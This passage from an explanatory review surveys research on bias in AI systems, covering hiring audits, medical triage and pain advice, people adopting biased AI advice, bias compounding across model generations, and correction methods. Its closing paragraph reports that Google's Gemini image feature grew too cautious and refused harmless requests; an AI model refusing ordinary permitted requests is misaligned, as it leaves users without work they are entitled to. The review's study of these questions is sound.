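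Part of that gap came from wording. The men's versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's used "empathetic" and the like, because people often describe men and women this way. In a smaller test with identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior recruiters. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. Women earn less than men on average, and a model asked to estimate a salary may be reproducing that difference. The estimate would still harm women if an employer used it to make an offer.

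Racial differences in the estimates were less consistent, perhaps partly because some of the signals of race were weak. Four models asked to identify the candidates' race recognised the white versions as white in only 8% of cases.

### Disability, dialect and other signals

Most of the audits above changed only race and gender, and none tested transgender identity or caste. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed awards related to disability. Wilson and Caliskan report that such résumés ranked first in only 25% of cases. Awards normally help a candidate, so this looks like a penalty, at least in GPT-4.

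Models may also penalise candidates for their dialect, since Hofmann's team found that they matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. One of the two conflicting studies of GPT-3.5 found discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation but none by race or gender. Developers have had strong reasons to test for racial and gender bias, and these results suggest that a model can do well on those tests while discriminating against other groups.

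Human recruiters discriminate on some of these grounds too. Keita and colleagues cite a review of nearly all the matched résumé experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that employers treated disabled and older candidates at least as badly as candidates from ethnic minorities. In the résumé experiment by Guilbeault's team, however, ChatGPT gave older applicants higher scores, although their résumés also tended to show more experience. No study has given a model and human recruiters the same test for disability bias, so it is unclear which would treat disabled candidates worse.

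### Compared with human employers

The field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters allows a rough comparison for race. In the table, a positive figure means white candidates received more callbacks.

| Who decided | White callback rate minus Black, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| American employers in the field experiment | +2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | +2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.0 |
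| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.1, indistinguishable from zero |
| The five models tested by Vohra and Ravikiran | +0.2, indistinguishable from zero |

Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5's gap exceeded the human one, which would mean the model amplified human bias. Their human figure of 1.6 points accounts for differences between employers and occupations, but GPT-3.5's gap only matched the overall human figure of 2.1 points. The later models in the table had a smaller gap than the employers or a gap in the opposite direction.

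The human figure describes how whole companies responded to applications, and some of them may already have used screening software. Percentage-point gaps are also hard to compare when overall success rates differ. A gap of 2 points matters more when employers call back only a few applicants than when models shortlist 56% of them, as in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit.

Even the penalties do not clearly show that models amplify human bias. An and colleagues calculated a 1.4-point disadvantage for Black men, which is smaller than the 2.1-point gap in the field experiment, but their figure depends on an assumed cut-off. Wilson and Caliskan's results look far worse, but they counted tests won and lost, which can't be compared with a callback rate. A similarity ranking could still be worse for Black men than the recruiter it replaces, and an employer would have to test the particular system to find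 out.

Many newer chatbots prefer Black candidates, which reverses the human bias even where the preference is larger than that bias, as in Llama 3.1 8B. If these models screened applicants alone, distinctively Black names would probably disadvantage people less at this step than they do with the average employer. White applicants with the same record would be treated unfairly instead, and Gao and colleagues consider bias in either direction unacceptable. They suspect that developers' later training caused the change, partly because the models that favour Black names also tend to favour women's. None of these audits compared a model before and after that training, or with the text it learned from, so they cannot show whether the model amplified, reduced or reversed a bias in its data.

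## Do language models give marginalised patients worse advice?

Researchers test medical advice much as they test hiring, by giving a model the same clinical case many times and changing only the patient's stated identity. In a large 2026 test, race and sex made little difference to how models rated pain. Other details, such as homelessness, income or an LGBTQIA+ identity, have changed how urgently models recommended treatment and which tests they suggested. Some of these changes gave marginalised patients more care, which isn't always better for them.

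### Which differences count as bias

Good medical advice can depend on who the patient is, whereas a CV should get the same score whatever name is on it. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a young woman has abdominal pain, and sickle cell disease is much more common among Black Americans than white Americans. It is harder to say when homelessness should change the advice. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient with pneumonia in hospital because the patient has nowhere to recover, but homelessness doesn't make a brain scan less useful.

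Some researchers therefore write cases in which identity should not matter. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) used clinician-written cases that call for the same first steps in women and men. Others start from real records and remove unsuitable ones. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), which studied how models rank emergency patients by urgency, left out obstetric cases and did not swap the gender in 22 others tied to one sex.

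Random variation in the models' answers may also explain part of any difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which six models chose a different clinical action in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeats of the same prompt.

The wording of a case can also hide bias. In a pilot for the pain study, each case included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied that number every time instead of assessing the pain. The researchers therefore removed the scores before the main test.

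### Stereotyped patients, from GPT-4 to reasoning models

Race-based medicine treats race as a biological cause of differences between patients, often on the basis of discredited ideas. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four commercial models with nine questions, some based on false beliefs that earlier researchers had found among medical trainees. According to Young and Matthews, every model repeated some debunked claims, and the answers varied when the team repeated the questions. In the best-known study of trainees, half of a sample of white medical students and residents held such beliefs, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. The models were repeating a human error, but the two studies don't show whether models or trainees made it more often.

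Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, tested GPT-4 on several medical tasks, including writing the kind of example patients used in teaching. GPT-4 often made the patient a member of the group most associated with the disease. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the writing test on two reasoning models from early 2025. They generated 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions and compared the patients with published US disease figures. If 40% of real patients with a condition were Black and 60% of the model's were, the error would be +20 percentage points.

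| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error for Black patients, in points | +15 | +44 | +31 |
| Conditions with a racial group more than 20 points out | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with gender more than 20 points out | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

This is amplification relative to population figures, and nothing suggests that reasoning reduced it. The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so the comparison between models is approximate. But the newer prompts specified a US population, which should have made the newer models more accurate.

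Both newer models exaggerated whichever gender was already more common among patients, as software does when it always picks the most likely option. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group but never included actual rates. Describing a typical patient is reasonable when someone asks for one example, but a teacher who generates hundreds of examples this way could train students to overlook a disease in everyone else. Docking and colleagues did not test whether the stereotypes affect diagnosis.

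### A thousand emergency cases

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a much larger test of recommendations in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half the cases were real and half synthetic. The models had to decide how urgent each case was, which tests and treatment to recommend, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

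*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the main results. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients than for a reference group. They recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They were more likely to recommend advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI, for high-income patients, and more likely to recommend no further tests for low-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines justified them.

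Mount Sinai describes the changes as occasional. With 1.7 million recommendations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of each gap matters more than its significance. The sixfold figure is large, but it doesn't show how many patients are affected, because a rise from 1% to 6% and a rise from 10% to 60% are both sixfold.

### When more care is a harm

In these results, the models mostly recommended more care for marginalised patients, but more care isn't always better. A mental health assessment can harm a patient who doesn't need one. If a model recommends it for a gay man with chest pain because he is gay, the recommendation implies that his symptoms are psychological, and a doctor who agrees may be slower to check his heart. Something similar already happens to women. Young and Matthews cite a review which found that clinicians more often attribute women's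 pain to psychological causes, and that this leads to too few investigations and delayed treatment.

A count of how much care a model recommends for each group can't settle whether the model is biased against that group, because the fairest recommendation is the one that matches the patient's medical need. Unnecessary procedures can cause bleeding or infection, and unnecessary scans can leave a patient with a bill. Greater urgency usually helps the patient who receives it, but in a crowded emergency department it makes someone else wait longer. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) therefore records separately whether a change of identity makes a model treat a child's case as too urgent or not urgent enough.

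Young and Matthews also describe an audit by Jarrett and colleagues that used patients' outcomes to judge which changes in priority were harmful. A history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or substance use led to harmful changes, while race, language and insurance did not. Homelessness also mattered in Omar's study. The two studies differ on race, possibly because Omar's team counted any difference from the reference group, including extra care.

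### Women and men in the emergency queue

*EQUITRIAGE* tested whether a patient's gender changes how urgent models judge their case to be, using records from a Boston hospital's emergency department. Five models scored each patient's urgency from 1 to 5 twice, once as a woman and once as a man, with a first name to match. The two scores differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

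Those percentages include changes in both directions. Nemotron-3-Super changed its score most often, but it gave the woman the less urgent score 0.92 times as often as the man. A split this even could come largely from unstable scoring. DeepSeek-V3.1's results are stronger evidence of bias against women, because it gave the woman the less urgent score 2.15 times as often as the man.

Gemini 3 Flash was in between, with a ratio of 1.34. Its score changed in 11.7% of pairs, compared with 0.4% when the researchers repeated the same prompt, so chance explains very few of the changes. The ratio implies that the woman was worse off in about 6.7% of pairs and the man in 5.0%, a net disadvantage for women of 1.7 percentage points. Most women would notice no difference, but a gap of that size would affect many patients in a busy hospital.

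DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to rank a woman behind an otherwise identical man, even though its scores matched later hospital admissions about equally well for women and men. A check based on group averages could have missed this problem.

### Pain, and how clinicians compare

Pain is the best area for comparing models with clinicians, because researchers have documented human bias there for decades. American studies have repeatedly found that patients from racial and ethnic minorities get less pain treatment than white patients. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men.

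Young and Matthews tested 17 models in November 2026, some of them at several settings. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released the month before. Each case had eight versions, which varied the patient's race (four groups) and sex (two), and the prompt either stated these or hinted at them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest gap in pain ratings was 0.17 points out of 10.

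The results for opioids were less precise. In 229 of 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases, the data ruled out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered the drug. That suggests the gap is smaller than the 11-point gap between women and men in the emergency department. The comparison is rough, since the hospital figures describe real patients whose injuries and illnesses varied. The written cases were also fairly clear-cut. In about half of the model settings tested on them, the model offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time. Bias might be greater in harder decisions.

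Under a less strict correction, six differences were significant, all in favour of Black patients. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered white men an opioid 84% of the time and Black men about 94%. The clinician who wrote the cases would have offered a low dose in every one, so by that standard the model under-treated white men. The researchers caution that another doctor might reasonably choose differently.

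The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white male patients, one version of Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of responses, and Llama 3.2 in 93%. Some models may still treat women's and men's pain differently. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication than men.

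To show that models amplify doctors' bias, researchers would have to give models and doctors the same cases and vary the patients' identities in the same way. UCLA Health's *Conversational artificial intelligence/large language model can accurately diagnose and triage health conditions* reports that GPT-4 performed about as well as board-certified physicians and equally well for patients of different races and ethnicities. The comparison with physicians covers accuracy, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 is more biased than they are.

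*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine models on medical notes that describe a patient in stigmatising language. All nine recommended less intensive treatment after reading such notes, much as human clinicians do. The models are clearly biased in the same direction as clinicians, but the result does not show that the models' bias is stronger. It also means that a model can treat a patient worse because of how an earlier doctor wrote about them, even if the patient's race has no direct effect.

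### What a summary leaves out

Care services in the United States and Britain already use language models to summarise long records, and these summaries can affect care even when they recommend nothing. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took notes about 617 older people from a London local authority and made a female and a male version of each note. Rickman excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the person's gender would change their meaning. Four models summarised both versions.

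Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Google's Gemma, also from 2024, used about 5% more words related to physical health and 8% more words related to mental health for men than for women. Counts of some words show that it also described men's needs more directly.

| Word | Women's summaries | Men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
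| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" was more common in women's summaries because Gemma often began them with phrases such as "The text describes", whereas it began men's with their condition. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Invented diagnoses were extremely rare, so most of the difference came from what Gemma left out about women.

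Both versions of each note contained the same facts, so the inequality came from the model, not the social workers who wrote the notes. Men's summaries were also more negative in tone. Someone who measured only tone might have concluded that Gemma was biased against men, but the negative details showed how much help the men needed.

Local authorities allocate care by need, and managers use these records to decide how quickly to act. A manager who reads that a man has a "complex medical history" may put him ahead of a woman with the same illnesses. An in-person assessment could correct that impression, but Rickman doubts it always would. The study did not test managers' decisions, so the effect on who receives care is plausible but unproven.

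### From test cases to real patients

Most test cases are written in tidy clinical language, which patients seldom use. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models become less accurate when patients describe an illness in their own words. Hofmann's dialect experiments suggest that a patient's way of speaking can also trigger a stereotype, even when the prompt never mentions race. An audit that changes only a label in a doctor's note would not detect either problem.

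The public already uses ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes a test of 960 ChatGPT Health responses to written cases. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, but the patient's race and gender had no significant effect. Even equal error rates can cause unequal harm, because people who can't easily see a doctor may rely more on the chatbot, and they have fewer chances to discover that its advice was wrong.

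In hospitals, a model's advice usually reaches the patient through a doctor. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases no better with a language model's help than with conventional resources, although the model did better on its own. Doctors evidently don't adopt everything a model suggests, so an audit of its recommendations can overstate its benefits and harms.

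Evidence of bias in deployed systems is firmer for older prediction software than for language models. Young and Matthews cite a study of a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' health needs from how much their care had cost. The algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients, because cost is a poor measure of illness when some groups receive less care. Researchers could detect this by comparing the algorithm's scores with the health of real patients. Omar's team planned similar work on language models, piloting them in hospitals and measuring their effects.

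## Do biased outputs spread to people and to later models?

Most audits examine only a model's output. But a recruiter may act on that output, and generated text or images may end up online, where later models learn from them. Experiments show that people adopt a model's bias, at least for a short time. It is less certain that bias grows from one model to the next, because it compounds only under particular conditions.

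### A recruiter with a biased assistant

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer corrects the tool's bias.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 Americans recruited online. Each participant read lists of five male candidates and had four minutes per list to choose three for interview. On each list, two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and the fifth was clearly unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose. Names and student societies signalled race. Other volunteers gave the four qualified résumés similar ratings for quality. The analysis left out choices that included the unqualified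 man, so every remaining choice favoured one group by two to one.

The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves so that they could control the bias. Participants saw the first list without advice, then the other three with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice, in random order. For the moderate level, the team ran three real embedding models on the résumés and copied or reversed the rates at which the models preferred white candidates. The severe advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The jobs were either high-status, such as nurse practitioner, or low-status, such as housekeeper.

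The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured the white candidates.

| Advice | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately for the others | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
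| Only white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Only the others | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its own. When it was severely biased, they followed its advice 85% to 91% of the time. Without advice, they had treated the groups about equally, so the advice introduced a bias they had not shown before. They did not amplify that bias, since their choices were never significantly more skewed than the advice.

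The experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The candidates were equally good, so participants never had to pass over a better one to accept its picks. A recruiter with one outstanding applicant might well ignore the AI. Participants also saw each level of bias only once, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, but the researchers still call for studies of professional recruiters.

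### When people resisted

The AI influenced even participants who rated its advice as poor. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice.

Among participants who said the advice was unimportant, severely biased advice shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it matched a familiar stereotype, favouring white men for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones. Advice that reversed the stereotype shifted their choices by 49.3 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people spot a familiar stereotype more easily. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

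The University of Washington reports that bias dropped by 13% among participants who took an Implicit Association Test before choosing candidates. According to the paper, the order of the tasks mattered overall, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was statistically significant.

### Learning a bias from an AI or a person

People can follow biased advice without becoming biased themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people's own judgements changed. They used the answers people gave before seeing the AI's.

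Their first experiment began with 50 people, who saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it amplified the bias, answering "sad" for 65% of new sets.

The cause was noise in the answers. When the researchers trained the classifier on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it labelled every set "sad". Nothing in the pictures predicted a random answer, so the classifier's best guess was always the slightly more common one.

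A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased classifier. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The share of their initial answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. Another group saw answers from human partners instead, and their share of "sad" answers was 51.5%, not significantly different from 50.6% beforehand.

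The human partners were less biased than the classifier, at about 55% "sad", so there was less bias to learn from them. Two further groups helped to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their supposed source. People who saw the AI's answers but thought they came from a person reached 55.3% by the last block. People who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI reached 54.6%. Both the stronger bias and the "AI" label therefore contributed. The label had a particularly large effect on whether people changed their minds. They switched 11% of the time when a human partner disagreed with them, and 32% of the time when they believed the human partner was an AI.

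The influence can also be beneficial. In a second task, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

### Pictures of financial managers

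Glickman and Sharot's experiments with sad faces and moving dots had little to do with marginalised groups, so they also ran one with Stable Diffusion. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs.

Before seeing these pictures, participants looked at six real faces at a time (a white, an Asian and a Black man, and a white, an Asian and a Black woman) and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, then viewed the generated pictures in groups of three, for 1.5 seconds each time, and repeated the task. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The share rose significantly more in the group that saw the managers than in the control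 group, and a follow-up experiment found the same effect.

A rise of 6 points after such brief exposure is notable, but the participants answered the same question right after seeing the pictures, and some may have treated the pictures as information about the job. Nobody has tested how long the change lasts. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, detected no change in people's beliefs after they saw a page of stereotyped search errors.

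Only the experiment with sad faces included a comparison with human partners. The experiment on financial managers did not include ordinary photographs with the same skew, so it cannot show that AI pictures influence people more than other pictures do. Guilbeault's experiment with Google's image search suggests that ordinary pictures also shift beliefs.

### How a skew could compound between models

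Bias can pass from one model to the next even if no one's beliefs change. People publish a model's output, developers collect it from the web, and the next model learns from it. Developers may also deliberately train a model on generated material.

Suppose a minority makes up 30% of the people in a collection of human-made pictures, and that each model shows the group only 80% as often as its own training data does. If every later model learns only from the previous one's pictures, the group's share after n models is:

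share = 30% × 0.8ⁿ

The table compares this with a case where half of each later model's training pictures are new human-made ones, still with a 30% minority share.

| Model | Minority share, generated data only | Minority share, half human data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 20.1% |

With generated data alone, the share falls towards zero. With half human data, it settles at 20%, which is still below the original 30%.

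This result depends on the assumed factor of 0.8. If each model copied its data exactly, the factor would be 1 and the share would stay at 30% in both columns. If developers tuned their models to show the minority more often, the factor could exceed 1 and the share would grow.

Very small groups can disappear by chance, even without a systematic skew. If 1% of a model's characters are non-binary and the next model learns from 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is non-binary, which would leave the next model with no examples to copy. Real training collections are far larger, but the same problem can affect rare combinations, such as an elderly non-binary engineer. Researchers call the wider loss of rare material "model collapse".

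Evidence on the amplification factor is mixed, so using a single factor for all models is a simplification. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained image generators on handwritten digits, 90% of them sixes and 10% nines. The shallowest network nearly matched those proportions, while deeper ones produced too many sixes. However, Zhang and colleagues found that their largest diffusion model deviated less from its training data than a smaller one did.

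### One round of generated pictures

Two studies from 2024, both using generators that are now old, tested what happens when generated pictures enter training data. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced 20% to 100% of the photographs in two captioned collections, one with nearly 2.8 million pictures, with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the same captions. They then trained new models to match pictures with text or to write captions, and measured bias by gender, age, ethnicity and skin tone.

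Bias did not generally increase. The matching model developed a wider gap between age groups in how easily it found their pictures, while a gender gap narrowed and a skin-tone gap stayed the same. Half of the 12 results for this model went up and down without a clear trend.

One of the two captioning models amplified a skin-tone bias. The researchers hid words that gave away a person's skin tone and had a program guess it from the rest of the caption. The score was the program's success with the model's captions minus its success with human ones. In that model, the score rose from 1.1 with real photographs to 3.1 with only generated pictures. In the other, it was 2.2 in both cases.

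Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed results. The photographs were already very unequal, with about nine lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned person in one set, so the generated pictures may have added little. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in groups, which may have hidden the signs of gender and age that a model would otherwise learn.

The captions probably affected the result too. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion added far less gender skew when prompted with training captions than with short prompts. Chen's team used the original captions throughout, which kept many of the human descriptions of gender. Pictures that people generate from a few words would be a harder test. Chen's study also covered only one round, so it could not show whether small changes build up over several.

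*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) added generated pictures to the training data of image classifiers over repeated rounds. The change in bias depended on the dataset, the classifier's design, how much bias the classifier had been exposed to and the quality of the generator. The datasets consisted mainly of digits, objects and animals, so the result concerns the mechanism more than any social group.

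### A model trained on its own biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran the most direct recent test on text in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds.

To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and two possible professions for each. For every profession, they subtracted its accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's, and combined the 28 differences:

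gap = √(average of the squared differences)

Squaring stops a gap that favours men from cancelling one that favours women.

The researchers had the model either continue the opening of a real biography or write a whole new one after seeing three real examples. In some runs they kept training the same model on its own text, while in others they trained a fresh copy each round on text from the previous round.

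| Training text | Gap at the start | Highest gap | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies throughout | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Same model, continued openings | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, whole biographies | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Fresh copy, continued openings | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Fresh copy, whole biographies | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap rose in all four runs with generated text but not with human text. Some of the changes followed familiar stereotypes. When the same model continued real openings, it went from being 9 points less accurate on male nurses than on female nurses to 43 points less accurate. The alternative label was "physician", so it was mistaking male nurses for physicians more often. For attorneys, the alternative was "paralegal", and women's disadvantage grew from 21 points to 49.

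Proskurina and colleagues call the pattern consistent, but in one run the gap returned almost to its starting size. By then, the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 25%, about chance level, and it had also become worse at identifying professions. A model that guesses at random treats men and women equally, so the gap may have shrunk because the model was failing rather than because it had become fairer.

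The results for individual professions were also unstable. In one run, the gap for nurses went from 8 points to 49 and then to 12 in consecutive rounds. The paper gives no margins of error, and it tests only gender in one very small model. It is still good evidence that a model's own text can increase its bias, although the bias did not grow steadily from round to round.

### Passing a person from model to model

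Bias can also change when models exchange material without retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had one model describe a photograph and another, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, generate a new picture from the description. They instructed the first model to focus on the person's emotion or activity, so it mostly wrote "the person" or "they". Each description was therefore an underspecified prompt for the image generator.

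| Original photographs | Group | Share in the originals | Share after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy faces | Women | 59% | 92% |
| Angry faces | Women | 34% | 84% |
| Happy faces | Asian people | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| Happy faces | Black people | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Dance and music | Women | 23% | 66% |
| Sports | Women | 9% | 20% |

*The figures for angry faces and sports come from adding up the paper's counts.*

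The people in the pictures also became younger. Among happy faces, the share of people aged 40 or over fell from 25% to 8%.

Some of these changes amplify an imbalance in the original photographs, and others reverse one. Women were already a majority of the happy faces, but they went from a minority of the angry faces to a large majority. The paper connects the shift with the stereotype that women are more emotional. However, women also became more common among neutral faces, so a general tendency to draw young women would explain the results at least as well.

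People labelled the original photographs and a model labelled the generated ones, so some of the differences may come from the labelling. The labelling difference is unlikely to explain the near disappearance of Asian people.

Dogan and colleagues used a single pass for most of the study because further passes changed the pictures very little in smaller tests. Nearly all of the skew appeared in the first pass, so it did not compound as it does in the invented calculation. A business that connects a model that describes pictures to one that draws them could therefore lose a group from its pictures in one pass.

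### What would stop a loop

New human data limits the skew, as the calculation shows, but may not remove it. In Proskurina's runs with continued openings, people had written nearly half the text, and the gap still grew. Human data also has biases. The first round of training on real biographies had already raised the model's gap from 10.3 to 13.2.

Choosing which generated pictures to publish can reduce bias or increase it. If 24 of a model's 100 pictures show the minority and the target is 30%, discarding 20 of the other 76 meets the target, because 24 of the remaining 80 is 30%. But people who publish only the pictures they find most attractive could make the skew worse, especially if they prefer pictures of the group the model already over-represents. Chen and colleagues recommend filtering for bias whether or not a collection contains generated pictures, because the original photographs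 may be more biased than the generated ones.

People can also interrupt the loop if they notice the bias. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's advice about German and Turkish job candidates once they noticed that it was biased. This protection is unreliable. Most participants in Wilson and colleagues' own study followed the AI even when it was severely biased, and participants in Glickman and Sharot's study underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

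### The full circle outside experiments

In a complete loop, a model's output would influence people's beliefs or decisions, these would shape new data, and a later model would be trained on that data. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that such loops can exist in hiring, policing and education. Its evidence for hiring is an experiment in which people screened résumés with a biased AI. None of the experiments above followed real decisions into the training data of a later model.

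Parts of the feedback loop between AI outputs, people and later models are visible in everyday life. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images are circulating online. C4, a dataset used to train language models, already contains what look like machine-generated imitations of African American English, although Deas and colleagues did not show how these texts affected a model.

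Comparing successive commercial models does not show whether biased outputs make later models more biased, because developers change the data, design and tuning at the same time. Women's underrepresentation in Stable Diffusion's pictures of occupations grew over three versions and then shrank in the fourth, and the evidence that language models become more biased with each generation is mixed. A feedback loop could be affecting either type of model, but to detect it, researchers would need to know how much of each model's undisclosed training data came from earlier models.

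## Do attempts at correction remove the bias?

Developers can often reduce a bias they target. The best recent methods for image generators produce a much more even mix of men and women, with little loss of picture quality. The gains do not reliably extend to groups the correction does not target. In language models, training that suppresses openly biased answers may leave covert bias unchanged or increase it.

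### Where developers can step in

Developers can first try to reduce bias in the training data, by adding examples of under-represented groups or deleting examples of over-represented ones. They can also copy existing text and swap the identity words, a technique described by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. For example, a copy of "He is an engineer" becomes "She is an engineer", so both pronouns appear equally often with that job. Corrections to the training data are expensive to revise, because a different idea of fairness would need a different dataset and a newly trained model.

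Developers can also keep the data and train the model further. *LightFair* (2025) adds small modules to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, one trained to correct gender bias and another to correct racial bias. A developer can load both together.

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources. Software between the user and the model might change "a doctor" to "a female doctor" in half of all requests. According to Yang and colleagues, prompt-based methods are the most common way of reducing bias in image generators. Their success depends on whether the images reflect the added words and whether the software leaves the right prompts unchanged.

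Steering acts later, nudging the picture towards one group at each step of generation. This is more precise than changing the guidance scale or the number of steps. For language models, the usual method is preference tuning.

### Fair Diffusion

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential steering method. The paper first audited about 150 occupations by comparing 1.83 million training pictures from LAION with the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gender skew was larger in the generated pictures than in the training data for 56% of occupations, smaller for 22%, and within 4 percentage points for the other 22%.

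Friedrich's team used CLIP to find the training pictures, and CLIP has its own gender associations. The mismatch between captions and prompts that Seshadri's team later identified may also explain some of the amplification.

The correction adds a second kind of guidance, which randomly pushes each picture either towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. With a 50% chance of each, about half the pictures should show women. A user can change the odds to get a different split, such as 70/30, and the software can use a lookup table to identify which prompts need correcting.

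The researchers set a target of 46% to 54% women. The median moved into this range both for occupations skewed towards men and for those skewed towards women. Individual occupations still varied, and many could still have missed the target. "Dishwasher" was a notable failure, partly because the word also means a machine. Instructions to show non-binary people gave unreliable results, so the success applies only to the balance between men and women.

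### Gemini's historical pictures

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in February 2024, and Google paused the feature about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests.

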